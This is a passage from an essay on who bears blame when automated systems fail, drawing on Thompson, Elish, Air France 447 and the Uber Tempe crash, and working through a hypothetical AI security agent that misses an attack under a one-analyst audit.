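The usual reply is that people made the choices that let the machine act. Somebody bought it, decided what it could do alone and chose who would watch it. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson, who works on the ethics of computing, argued that a responsibility gap comes from people setting up their institutions so that nobody has to answer, not from the technology itself. Matthias's point about prediction still holds, but it matters less than it seems to. A hospital can't predict which patient will react badly to a drug, but it can know that some will, and prepare.

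Blame can be hard to place even without software. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. He proposed judging each person on what they contributed and on whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group. On this view, "someone else would have done it anyway" is a poor excuse, and ignorance is no excuse for officials who should have found out.

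In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When such a system fails, the nearest person absorbs the blame, even if they barely controlled it, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at that height had to take over within seconds. Many accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' errors.

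A car crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that the operator of an automated system can be held criminally responsible after it fails, and why blaming the operator needs some care. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but failed to recognize her as a pedestrian. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

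Vasquez looks like an example of a crumple zone, except that investigators found she had been streaming a television show on a phone. She had some control, because an attentive person would probably have braked. Uber can be guilty too, because its decision to leave one person alone with a dull task made inattention more likely. Oddly, only Vasquez faced charges.

### One analyst and 400 closures

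Suppose a company's AI agent handles security alerts at night, and one analyst audits the alerts it has closed. Two analysts shared the shift until the spring, when an executive cut one of the posts to save money. One night the agent closes 400 alerts, including one triggered by a real attack. The analyst never opens that alert, and by morning the intruder has copied the customer database.

The analyst could not have properly checked all 400 closures. If 65% of an eight-hour shift is available for casework, as assumed earlier, the analyst has 312 minutes, or 47 seconds per closure. If a proper recheck takes ten minutes, one analyst could recheck only 31 closures in a shift, and checking all 400 would take 13 analysts.

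At the 54% detection rate from Microsoft's phishing trial, one analyst making 31 random rechecks has about a 4% chance of catching the attack, and two analysts have about an 8% chance. The executive can fairly say that keeping the second analyst would probably have made no difference that night.

The excuse is weaker over a year. If one closure in 1,000 is wrong, the agent closes about 146 real attacks a year on the night shift. Two analysts would catch about 12 of them and one would catch six. The cut is a minor cause of this breach but a much clearer cause of about six extra missed attacks a year, which is what the executive chose. Thompson's method has trouble if we apply it only to single outcomes, because a decision can contribute very little to each one and a lot to the total.

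Control and knowledge come out differently for each person:

| Person | What they controlled | When blame is fair | Most likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Which 31 closures to recheck | They ignored an obvious priority or recorded checks they hadn't done | Dismissal |
| CISO | What the agent could close, and the size of the audit | They never compared 400 closures with the time available | Dismissal, or a fine in regulated finance |
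| Executive | The second post | Someone warned them, or they didn't ask | Probably none |
| Directors | Approval of the arrangement | They never asked how often the agent was wrong | A claim by the company, in countries with laws like Germany's |
| Vendor's managers | The model and the claims about its accuracy | They knew that the claims were exaggerated | A lawsuit against the vendor |

Of the three, the CISO has the weakest defense. Dividing the length of a shift by 400 shows that the audit was not real, so the CISO cannot plead ignorance. The CISO could also have reduced the number of alerts the agent closed alone, or told the board that people checked about 8% of them. If the CISO told the board that a person reviewed every closure, the case resembles Abarca's.

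Suppose, though, that the CISO objected, writing to the executive in March that one analyst could check only 31 closures a night, and the executive cut the post anyway. The executive had been warned and so bears most of the blame. The CISO still had some control, because the company could have changed the agent's permissions after the cut. The email would help the CISO in front of a regulator but hurt the company.

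The executive has a better defense than critics of staff cuts usually admit. Without the agent, two analysts spending 17 minutes on each simple alert would have read about 37 of the 400. An agent that recognizes most attacks, backed by one person, may well protect customers better than those two analysts. If the executive had test results showing this, the decision was reasonable and a breach doesn't make it blameworthy. If the executive considered only the salary saved, it was luck that no breach happened before that night.

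The law matches this distribution of blame poorly. Article 20 of NIS2 covers an executive who sits on the management body, but may not cover one who runs operations two levels below it. NIS2 also has a wider rule for people with authority to make decisions on the organization's behalf, though how far down it reaches depends on national law. In the US, the lower-ranking executive would probably not face action from regulators or shareholders.

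Elish's account describes the analyst's position well. Every closed alert in the audit log carries the name of an analyst, the person with the least power to change anything. Analysts may feel less accountable when software shares the decision, but an investigator reading the log will still find their names. An employer that dismisses the analyst can also keep the agent and the budget, and go on believing that the process works.

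The Tempe case suggests one qualification. If the analyst clicked "reviewed" on all 400 alerts, they told their managers something false, and the managers lost the best evidence that the audit wasn't working. The analyst deserves some blame for that, even though it didn't cause the breach, but much less if the software offered no other button or the SOC manager expected a 100% completion rate every morning. An analyst who records that they reviewed 31 alerts and left 369 unopened is in a far stronger position, both morally and in an employment dispute.

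The problem of many hands is easier to see here than Matthias's responsibility gap. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would close this alert, but everyone involved could have known that it would close some real alerts, so they can be held to account for how they prepared.

The night would have come closer to a true gap in responsibility if the agent had escalated this type of alert correctly for a year, the company had tested it with staged attacks, and two analysts had been on duty with a manageable workload. The vendor would also have tried its latest model on a few clients before releasing it to the rest, and the agent would then have closed the alert for a reason that no test had revealed. In that case no individual would seem to deserve blame, though the company would still have to explain the breach to its customers and might have to compensate them.
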